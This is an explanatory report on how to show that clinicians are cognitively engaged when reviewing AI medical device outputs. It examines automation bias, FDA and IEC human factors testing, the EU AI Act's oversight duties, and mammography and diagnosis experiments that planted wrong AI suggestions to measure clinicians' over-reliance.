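# How to show that clinicians are cognitively engaged with AI-enabled medical devices

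## What it means for a clinician to be engaged with an AI device

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical device, often software alone, in which a trained model produces some of the output. Some mark possible tumours on scans, some estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and newer ones draft reports and messages. Many leave the final decision to a clinician, and manufacturers and regulators count that clinician's review as a protection against the model's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as "the final filter", but warns that this depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

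Suppose two radiologists receive the same chest X-ray with the same correct AI-drafted report. One reads the image, compares it with the draft and signs. The other reads the draft, finds it plausible and signs without looking at the image. Both produce the same signed report and the same good result for the patient. Now suppose the draft leaves out a small nodule. The radiologist who reads the image has a fair chance of noticing it, but the one who reads only the draft cannot. If the device is usually right, a hospital could go a long time before seeing a case in which the two radiologists' results differed.

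### A working definition

As a working definition, a clinician is cognitively engaged with an AI device when they interpret its output, form their own judgement and respond to its errors. An observer can look for signs of each.

Interpretation means knowing what the output states and what it leaves open. A radiologist who reads "no acute findings" in a draft should know which findings the device checks for, because the draft gives no information about any others. Clinicians do not need to understand the model's inner workings to do this. In *Beyond Automation*, a concept paper on medical responsibility, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) ask only that clinicians be able to assess an output against clinical evidence, their knowledge of the patient and their professional judgement.

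An independent judgement is a conclusion based on the image, the examination or the history, not on the AI's answer. It can agree with the AI, and usually will. Responding to an error means noticing it and acting on it, such as by editing the draft, overruling the score or calling a colleague. A junior doctor who notices an error in a draft but signs it anyway, for lack of time or authority, has not protected the patient.

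Engagement differs from nominal oversight, in which a hospital assigns a clinician to review the output but nothing shows that the review affects the decision. Tambone and colleagues describe how automation can turn an independent evaluator into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, calls a "nominal" human in the loop insufficient where clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack the time to question outputs or face too many of them. The term "nominal oversight" describes the evidence and is not an accusation, so it applies even when a radiologist has read the image, until someone can show that the reading affects the decision.

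No regulator appears to have defined cognitive engagement. The nearest legal text is the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and disregard or reverse it. It addresses independent judgement only indirectly, through a duty to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is not regulated as a device. One condition, according to the transcript that the consultancy Innolitics published as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that one purpose of the software is to let a professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. Both texts concern what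 the product makes possible, but a radiologist who can check a draft may still not do so. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does not seem to define cognitive engagement either. Innolitics' long account of it, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists automation bias as one item for testing but does not mention cognitive engagement.

### Following too readily and refusing too readily

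Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow but signs an automated draft reading "lungs clear" has shown it. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workload make it worse. Hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve those conditions, and clinicians may get that relief by reviewing less carefully. FDA's guidance also links automation bias to time-sensitive decisions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

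Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. It affects where the clinician looks, whereas automation bias affects how the clinician weighs what they have seen. A complacent radiologist misses a shadow on the image because, after several hundred correct drafts, they have stopped studying the images. A more accurate model can therefore lead clinicians to review its output less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of twelve regular AI users interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

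Dissanayake and colleagues regard checking every action of a capable system as unnecessary and burdensome, and they define effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed. That seems right for someone supervising a coding assistant. It works badly for a device whose safety depends on review of every output, because a radiologist who wants to skip the easy cases has to identify them without reading the images.

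Treating these lapses as defects of character would also be a mistake. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A screen that shows the draft before the image, or a worklist that allows forty seconds per case, may cause more lapses than carelessness does.

The opposite fault is rejecting correct advice. One form is algorithm aversion, which *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a paper about patients, describes as reluctance to trust algorithms even when they outperform people. *SimClinician* (2025), which presents a simulation testbed for psychologists working with AI, links professionals' resistance to correct recommendations with uncertainty and reputational risk when there are no norms for using the AI.

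Some invented numbers show why both faults matter for measurement. A device drafts 200 reports and 10 contain an error. A radiologist who signs everything ends up with 190 correct reports, or 95%, and catches no errors at all. A radiologist who rejects everything catches all 10 and throws away 190 good drafts. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so it takes two figures to describe:

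- the share of correct outputs that the clinician follows (100% for the radiologist who signs everything, 0% for the one who rejects everything);
- the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrules (0% and 100%).

Overall accuracy combines performance on correct and wrong drafts, so it mostly reflects the 190 correct drafts rather than the 10 wrong ones. The share of errors caught is also very imprecise, since each error caught or missed changes it by ten percentage points.

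### Trust, workload, satisfaction and competence

Trust is an attitude towards the device, while engagement is something the clinician does with a particular case. A doctor at the end of a long shift can distrust a tool and still accept its output without checking it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "calibrated trust", in which clinicians neither dismiss the AI by reflex nor accept it blindly. Even calibrated trust doesn't guarantee engagement, because a radiologist who correctly believes that a device is right 95% of the time might take that as a reason to stop examining the scans.

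Workload is also a poor measure of engagement. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney and obstetric care, clinicians reported less mental workload with the AI even though the senior ones used it for verification and criticism. Low workload can mean that the software has taken over tedious data gathering or that the clinician has stopped thinking, and high workload can come from a bad interface. Satisfaction is even less informative, since a clinician may like a device because it spares them the reading.

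Competence is harder to separate from engagement, because both help clinicians catch errors. A trainee may miss a nodule after studying the image for five minutes, and an expert may miss it by never opening the image. The trainee needs teaching, while the expert needs a different workflow or habit. A skilled radiologist who ignores the AI and reads every film alone would score well on both reliance figures, so good figures alone do not establish engagement with the device. Competence can also change with use. AHRQ raises the concern that prolonged reliance on automation erodes a clinician's ability to do the task unaided.

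### Why engagement has to be inferred

An observer cannot see a clinician form a judgement, only indirect evidence of it: how long the image stayed open, where the clinician looked, what they edited, how they answered a question about the case, and what they finally decided.

Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (people's own sense of how vigilant they were), behavioural oversight (visible checking) and effective oversight (checking that could actually reveal the fault). These differed in their experiment with 36 people reviewing an AI agent's code, who were often confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. The task resembles signing a drafted report, since the reviewer receives finished, plausible work and nothing fails visibly when it is wrong, although programmers are not clinicians and a doctor answers to a licensing body. This is a good reason not to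 accept a clinician's own report of having been careful.

Behaviour is also ambiguous. Steady activity in a log may be careful inspection or routine clicking, and a period with no activity may be close reading. Experienced clinicians learn to pick out the most relevant cues and grasp a clinical scene quickly, according to *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 summary of a paper in The Lancet Digital Health. One doctor could therefore read a chest X-ray fully in the eight seconds that another spends glancing at it.

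So a measure of engagement needs its own validation before anyone relies on it, and that seems to require establishing three things.

A measure of engagement should fall when engagement falls and hold steady when only the interface or the difficulty of the case changes. One way to check this is to give some readers the AI's draft without the image. These readers cannot form an independent judgement, so a measure that scores them as highly as readers who have the image is measuring something other than engagement. The raw rate at which clinicians override the AI looks like a weak measure because, as *SimClinician* notes, it also depends on whether the advice is given as a category or a probability and on how assertive it sounds.

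Clinicians who score higher on a measure of engagement should catch more of the AI's wrong outputs, on cases that weren't used to develop the measure, and this should still hold after adjusting for skill. Without this link, a manufacturer has no reason to think that the diligent-looking behaviour it measures protects patients.

A measure of engagement must be hard to score well on without doing the work. Viewing time is easy to fake, because a radiologist who knows that the hospital counts it can leave the image open while answering email.

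Viewing time does poorly on the last of these and only moderately on the others, but it can rule out an independent reading if the log shows that the radiologist never opened the image. Having the image on screen for a minute is only weak evidence that the radiologist read it independently. Many process measures, meaning records of how a decision was made rather than whether it was correct, can likewise expose nominal oversight more easily than they can demonstrate engagement.

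### What the clinician reviews, by type of device

**Detection aids** mark suspicious areas on an image. The clinician has to judge each mark and also search the rest of the image. Complacency does its harm during that search, because a tumour the device missed is in an area that looks like any other unmarked area, whereas the radiologist can see a false mark and reject it.

**Triage tools** reorder a worklist or send an alert so that urgent cases come first. A radiologist may eventually read every scan in full, flagged or not, so the main harm from a missed emergency is delay. Engagement here means considering that the order may be wrong, for instance by moving a patient up when the referring doctor's note suggests a more urgent problem than the AI's ranking does. A study that only examined how clinicians handle flagged cases would miss this.

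**Risk scores** estimate a patient's probability of an outcome, and the clinician has to decide whether the estimate fits this patient and whether it should change the treatment. Tambone and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a child with congenital heart disease, for whom software predicts a high risk of a drug reaction and suggests modifying the medicine. If an equally good alternative exists, switching is sensible. If the medicine is keeping the child stable and the alternatives carry substantial risks, it may be better to continue it under closer monitoring, even though the prediction is sound. Declining the suggestion in that case doesn't indicate error or aversion to the software, so agreement is an especially poor measure of engagement with risk scores. Clinicians also have less time to think about some scores than others. Under FDA's guidance, a score for future cardiovascular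 events based on a few routine measurements can escape device oversight, while the same score for the next 24 hours is a device, so clinicians have less time to think about the regulated version.

**Text-drafting tools** produce reports, summaries or messages for a clinician to correct and sign. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two tools that draft chest X-ray findings, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. This status speeds development and FDA review but does not permit sale. To review a draft, the clinician has to check it against its source, because a draft can read well even when it invents a finding or omits a real one. If the draft summarises the radiologist's own findings, those findings are the source. If the software has read the image itself, the radiologist has to read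 the image too.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a fuller review, in which twenty primary care physicians studied each case, edited the drafted message to the patient where they saw fit and decided whether there was enough information to send it. They also rated how clinically significant their edits were. These ratings are useful because a count of edits does not distinguish a moved comma from a changed diagnosis, and a correct draft may need no edits.

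## What human factors rules ask of manufacturers today

Human factors engineering means designing equipment around what people can see, understand and do. In medicine, it has traditionally focused on errors such as a nurse pressing the wrong button on a pump or misreading a display. A manufacturer trying to show that clinicians engage with its AI device will probably start here, because the field already has an accepted way of testing users before a device goes on sale.

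Two documents describe the process. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law. IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for usability engineering, another name for human factors engineering. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, lists the standard's 2015 edition among those FDA recognises. The two documents describe similar processes, and the details below come from FDA.

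### From risk analysis to validation test

The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, a table of everything the user does with the device, what could go wrong at each step and what harm could follow. In one example, FDA lists seven tasks for a blood glucose meter, starting with putting the test strip in the meter and ending with interpreting the number and deciding what to do about it. Mental work therefore counts as a task, so a manufacturer can list "judge whether the draft matches the image" as well as "press start".

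The manufacturer uses this table to identify the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. FDA classifies tasks by the severity of the harm rather than its likelihood, because the likelihood of a use error is very hard to estimate and testing reveals some errors that nobody anticipated.

The wording of these tasks affects what the manufacturer tests. For a device that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), the manufacturer might write "respond to the marker" as the critical task, or it might add "search the parts of the picture that have no marker". Only the second wording leads to a test of whether the doctor still searches for growths the device has not marked.

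Manufacturers then run formative studies, which are small tests of unfinished designs. In a cognitive walk-through, a facilitator leads participants through the device and encourages them to think aloud. In simulated use, participants work more independently, for example on a manikin. The manufacturer's employees can take part at this stage. When a study exposes a problem, FDA prefers a change to the design over a warning or more training, because users may not have the manual at hand and may forget what they have learned.

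Manufacturers run the human factors validation test at the end of development, on the final design. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both radiologists and emergency doctors could need 30. Participants should live in the United States and not work for the manufacturer. They perform every critical task under realistic conditions, with dim lighting or interruptions if those could affect use. Their training should match what customers will get, and some time should pass between the training and the test, though FDA accepts an hour's lunch break in some cases.

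The manufacturer collects evidence in three ways:

- **Observation.** A facilitator watches each task and records use errors, signs of confusion and "close calls", in which the user makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm.
- **Knowledge questions.** Some understanding doesn't show in behaviour, such as knowing never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room. The facilitator asks about it in open, neutral questions.
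- **Interviews.** Afterwards the participant explains each error and describes anything confusing. FDA does not allow interviews to replace observation, partly because users may not have noticed their errors.

The analysis is qualitative. FDA wants the manufacturer to trace each serious error to its cause and fix the interface if it can, and it sets no numerical pass mark. The figure of 15 users comes from a 2003 software study by Faulkner, in which samples of that size found at least 90% of the known usability problems and 97% on average. A sample of 15 is suited to finding faults in an interface, but it can establish little about an error rate, as the worked validation plan later in this report shows.

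### How much of this bears on engagement

FDA's 2016 guidance defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, could cause harm and does not come solely from device failure. Suppose a radiologist signs an AI draft that leaves out a nodule. The device has failed, but if the manufacturer expected the radiologist to catch omissions, the radiologist has failed too, and the miss can count as a use error. A manufacturer that claims clinician review as a safeguard should therefore find it hard to blame only the software for the missed nodule.

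FDA also asks manufacturers to consider rare situations in which an error could do serious harm, and to test them if the severity warrants it. A wrong output from a usually accurate model fits that description. If every output in the validation test is correct, a radiologist who reads only the drafts will pass. So a manufacturer has good reason to plant errors in the test, although the guidance doesn't specifically ask for them.

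Some of FDA's rules on method also exclude evidence about how users think. FDA does not accept thinking aloud in the validation test, although it is the most direct way to hear someone reason, because people don't normally talk through their work. Manufacturers also should not time tasks unless speed matters clinically. Both rules are sensible for an ordinary device, and not timing tasks avoids mistaking a slow reader for a careful one. But the rules leave manufacturers with only observed results, knowledge questions and interviews. A knowledge question doesn't show whether a doctor uses the knowledge, since a doctor can answer correctly that the device tends to miss flat growths and then not look for them.

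The length of the test is a bigger problem. A participant who first used the device that morning has had no time to become complacent about it. Participants also know that they are being watched. FDA warns that people in formative studies can be unrealistically careful, and there is no obvious reason why they would be less careful in the final test. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather, 2025) criticises the IEC standard and similar frameworks for concentrating on laboratory settings and not being tailored to AI. It cites a Google Health study in Thai clinics, where software for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected many images that human readers could have assessed, so staff had more work and patients waited longer. FDA allows validation under actual conditions of use where simulation is inadequate, and gives prosthetic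 limbs and home dialysis machines as examples. Reliance that develops over months seems to be another case where simulation is inadequate.

Some clinicians know the rule and ignore it. In one of FDA's hypothetical tests, several users of a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." FDA treats the remaining risk as acceptable because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. A manufacturer could make the same argument about radiologists who sign drafts without reading them, but it would be much weaker. A missed cancer is worse than most fingertip infections, and design can change this behaviour, for example by withholding the draft until the radiologist has opened the image.

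### What a manufacturer now sends to FDA

For years manufacturers were often unsure whether a submission needed human factors test data. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), final guidance that the agency issued on 29 May, is meant to settle this and applies to submissions from 1 August. It is not binding, and it complements the 2016 guidance without replacing it. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, the slides for an FDA briefing in July, set out its four decision points:

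- **A:** Is this a modification of an existing device? A new device also counts if the manufacturer is drawing on human factors work for a similar interface of its own. If yes, go to B. If no, go to C.
- **B:** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, place of use, training or labelling? If no, the submission is in Category 1. If yes, go to C.
- **C:** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any? If no, Category 2. If yes, go to D.
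- **D:** Given the interface's history and complexity, and how well existing safeguards work, should FDA see new validation data? If no, Category 2. If yes, Category 3.

| Category | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a high-level summary of the human factors evaluation |
| 2 | The above, with a rationale for sending no new validation data, descriptions of the users, uses, training and interface, and a summary of known use problems |
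| 3 | A full report, adding the use-related risk analysis, earlier studies and the validation test |

Point D is new. Under the 2022 draft, a yes at point C led straight to Category 3, as *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains. Practitioners differ on what this will change. *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance* (Strochlic, 2026) welcomes the freedom to reuse old data and to offer a well-supported justification in place of new test data. Lenz expects FDA's reviewers to keep asking for test results and thinks more devices may need a study.

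The test of complexity is hard to apply to AI devices. According to Lenz, a complex interface involves programming, monitoring or maintenance, or many steps such as connections and selections. A detection aid may only draw a box on a screen, which is simple to operate, but deciding whether to trust the box can be very hard. FDA's staff seem aware of the difficulty. In the transcript of the July briefing (FDA, 2026, published under the same title as the slides), Maiorana said that one reason for not defining "complex" was that features such as AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what it means.

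### A lesion detector with a better algorithm

One of FDA's examples shows how the scheme handles reliance. A company that already sells software for marking possible lesions during gut examinations improves the algorithm's ability to detect them, without changing the interface. The answer is yes at point A and no at point B, so the submission falls into Category 1. Fiala and Maiorana provide two short paragraphs of sample wording for the company to use. These state that the change does not affect the interface, labelling or training, that the users and uses are the same, and that the company is therefore submitting no additional human factors test data.

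The weakness is that users may respond to a device's performance as well as its appearance. In an invented example, 100 polyps (growths that can turn cancerous) come into view, and the old version marks 80 of them. The doctor accepts those marks, searches the rest of the picture, and finds half of the other 20, for a total of 90. The new version marks 85. If the doctor searches as before, they will find half of the other 15 and the total will rise to between 92 and 93. If they come to trust the device more and find only a fifth of the 15, the total will fall to 88, and patients will be worse off even though the device marks five more polyps. The doctor has to find at least a third of the 15 to keep the total from falling below 90.

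This does not show that doctors would relax so much. Few would notice a rise from 80 to 85 without being told, and FDA's assumption that nothing changes for the user is reasonable for a small improvement that nobody advertises. It is less reasonable for a large improvement, or for an algorithm that finds more lesions but also produces many more false markers, since doctors would see those markers in every procedure. The 2016 guidance describes a hypothetical user who ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms from the same device, and it suggests reducing the false alarms as one remedy. In that example, FDA accepts that a device's track record can change how people respond to an unchanged warning.

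FDA has also recognised the risk for this type of device. Its classification order in the Federal Register (2023), which followed the agency's 2021 decision on a product called GI Genius, lists false positives and false negatives "due to user overreliance on the device" among the risks to health. To address that risk, the order requires a label that warns against overreliance and a usability assessment that demonstrates that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly. Unlike guidance, these requirements are binding.

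The order raises another doubt about Category 1. It requires the label to summarise the results of testing the algorithm, and a better algorithm will normally have new results. If the company updates the label, the answer at point B seems to become yes. FDA puts another of its examples, an implanted pump with an enlarged reservoir, in Category 2 because the company has to state the new volume in the labelling. The lesion detector stays in Category 1 only because FDA stipulates that its labelling does not change. In Category 2, the company would at least have to explain why the upgrade affects no critical task. If its risk analysis lists searching the unmarked picture as a critical task, it would also have to address reliance.

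FDA has an answer to part of this criticism. At the briefing, Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device faces the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3. The category determines only what the manufacturer submits, not which human factors work it should do, and FDA recommends keeping the records either way. The company with the better detector therefore still has to decide, under its own procedures, whether to test its users again. Lenz thinks FDA may look more closely at such records during inspections. Even so, a company that never considers reliance can submit its two paragraphs, and a reviewer would have to ask an extra question to discover the omission.

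### Where FDA addresses AI directly

FDA's fullest treatment of the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which it published in January 2025 as a draft labeled "not for implementation". It was still a draft in February 2026, when Henry and Forton (2026) described its human factors content in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* for the consultancy Emergo by UL.

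On their account, usability in the draft means that users consistently and correctly understand, interpret and apply the information from the device. This definition covers much of what engagement means. The risk analysis should include the risks of users relying on the AI too much or too little. The validation test should cover how users interpret outputs, even when the device is physically simple to use, and whether they recognise when to question or override an output. For a tool that predicts sepsis, the manufacturer should assess whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and the model's level of confidence. In some cases, the manufacturer might also have to compare clinicians using the AI with clinicians using a similar device without AI.

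A test along these lines could produce evidence of engagement, particularly the part about overriding. The sepsis example is less demanding, because a clinician can correctly explain that a raised heart rate triggered the alert and still accept a false alarm without examining the patient. Henry and Forton also suggest that the device display its confidence and require users to check its output when confidence falls below a threshold. This safeguard would help with doubtful cases but not with errors the model makes at high confidence, and it could lead clinicians to assume that the remaining outputs need no checking.

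In its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, FDA determines which software it regulates using, among other conditions, whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and whether urgent decisions raise the risk of automation bias. Manufacturers make no device submission for software that meets all the conditions for exemption, so FDA receives no human factors test results for it. Clinicians must have the opportunity to review the basis for the software's recommendations, but the manufacturer does not have to show FDA that they do so.

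A third text, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, is a short list of principles that FDA first issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. One principle is to emphasize the performance of the "human-AI team" over that of the model in isolation. This is a good corrective to studies that test only the software. But a team can perform well even when its human member contributes nothing, like the radiologist in the earlier example who signed all 200 drafts.

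### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to a design specification than a test. A provider complies by building a system that people can oversee. A cautious provider would probably run a user study to prove that they can, but the article does not require one or specify how many errors the overseers should catch.

According to *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Article 26(2) separately requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the wording appears to let a hospital comply with just a name on a rota and a training certificate, which would make the oversight nominal.

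These duties will be legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they do not yet apply to medical devices. The compliance guide gives August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date appears to apply to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, and so to most medical devices. Until then, European manufacturers work mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which concerns safety and performance and applies alongside the Act.

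So the binding texts mostly require manufacturers to give clinicians the means to engage. The order on lesion detectors goes furthest, because it mentions overreliance and requires a usability assessment, but that assessment only has to show that users *can* use the device correctly. The 2025 draft comes closest to addressing whether clinicians question the AI when they should, but manufacturers are free to disregard it.

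### A proposal to fill the gap

Mathias and colleagues, a team led from Dresden, published a practical guide in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that tries to work these matters into the documents manufacturers already prepare. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the university's account of the paper, says the team examined standards, regulatory guidance and research, and held discussions with clinical, regulatory and human factors experts. They concluded that current approval requirements only partly cover the risks that arise when people use AI devices.

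The guide lists seven such risks. Three directly concern engagement: misinterpreting the output, trusting the device too much or too little, and automation bias. The others are loss of skill, stress caused by the technology, use of the device beyond its original purpose ("indication creep"), and errors resulting from changes to the system or from its different operating modes.

Its seven recommendations cover the device's whole life. Before sale, the manufacturer should define who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the human and which to the system. For the colonoscopy software, the manufacturer would state that the doctor remains responsible for searching the unmarked picture, and could then test whether doctors do so. The manufacturer should also make outputs easy to understand, fit them into existing work, train users where necessary and provide a safe fallback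 if the system fails. After sale, it should systematically monitor for misuse and overreliance, correct them, and tell users about changes to the system so they can adjust how they work.

These last two recommendations suit the improved lesion detector better than FDA's Category 1 does. A company that followed them would tell doctors that the algorithm had changed, then check whether the way they search had changed too. The announcement might itself lead doctors to rely on the device more, which is a good reason to check as well as announce. The team kept the guide's recommendations general so that they fit many kinds of device, and has yet to test them in pilot projects. Manufacturers that adopt them must still choose their own measure of overreliance and decide how much is too much.

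## Experiments that show clinicians wrong AI outputs

The most direct way to test whether clinicians catch an AI device's errors is to show them some. In a laboratory, researchers can choose cases whose diagnosis they know, pair some of them with a wrong AI output (a planted error) and count how often participants accept it.

Experiments of this kind leave little doubt that clinicians often follow wrong advice. A manufacturer also needs to know whether the users of its own device tell right outputs from wrong ones, and whether they do so by judging the case themselves.

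### A mammography experiment from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with help from what they believed was a new AI product. It was a mock-up, and the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Pictures in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) show that the screen appeared to load and analyse each image, then displayed a heat map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from this experiment.

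Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 usually leads to an early follow-up scan, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
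|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a test with only correct outputs would have found no difference between a beginner and someone with 15 years' practice. On the 12 wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating two or three times on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six times. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean needless follow-up or biopsies.

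Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without the supposed AI, so it is unknown how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. Harder images could explain some of the fall of 60 percentage points, but probably not all of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the figures describe reactions to purported advice and do not carry over directly to a device in use. The figures also date from 2023, and radiologists who have since worked with real products may trust them more, or know their faults better.

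### Biased models and altered advice

A second experiment from the same year, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did measure unaided performance. In an online survey, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

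Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI. They saw the next six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map that explained each prediction by highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on. For the biased models, the heat map highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

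Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heat map. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with a heat map. The 2.3-point difference between the last two figures had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may not have reduced the harm from the biased models.

This result suggests that showing an explanation on the screen is weak evidence that clinicians interpret the output. A doctor who understood that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from bones had good reason to ignore it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice and was surprised when they did not. Some participants may never have learned to read a heat map, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. The participants were also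 fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a web survey rather than treating patients.

Measuring clinicians' unaided accuracy separates the harm from wrong advice from the lost benefit of right advice. Without heat maps, accuracy was about 76% with the good model and 62% with a biased one, a gap of 14 points. Unaided accuracy was about 73%, so about 3 of those points are lost benefit and the other 11 are harm. An experiment that only compares right advice with wrong advice cannot separate the two.

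*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with this limitation. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

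Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This probably understates the effect of reading a flawed recommendation. Three of the six cases were the same for both groups, so if the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician also notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw a planted error. However, the study had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference is the benefit that correct advice gave the other doctors.

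The course evidently did not make these doctors immune. Whether it helped is unknown, because everyone took it.

### Newer trials

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes made by a real product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked.

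For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled for further tests) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. For normal mammograms with false marks, however, their median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software displayed three false marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the software on.

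These results may mean that experienced readers check a mark and dismiss it if it is wrong, but search less where the software has marked nothing. The readers may instead have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The design can't fully exclude this because the unaided round always came first. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge: the software came from a single vendor, there were few cases in which it correctly marked nothing, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

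AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The team moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). With heat maps, this fell to 32 of 180 (17.8%).

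That seems to contradict Jabbour and colleagues, but practice may explain part of the improvement, because the Milan readers always used the heat maps last, after two passes through the same images. The way the team made the planted errors may explain more of it, as discussed below.

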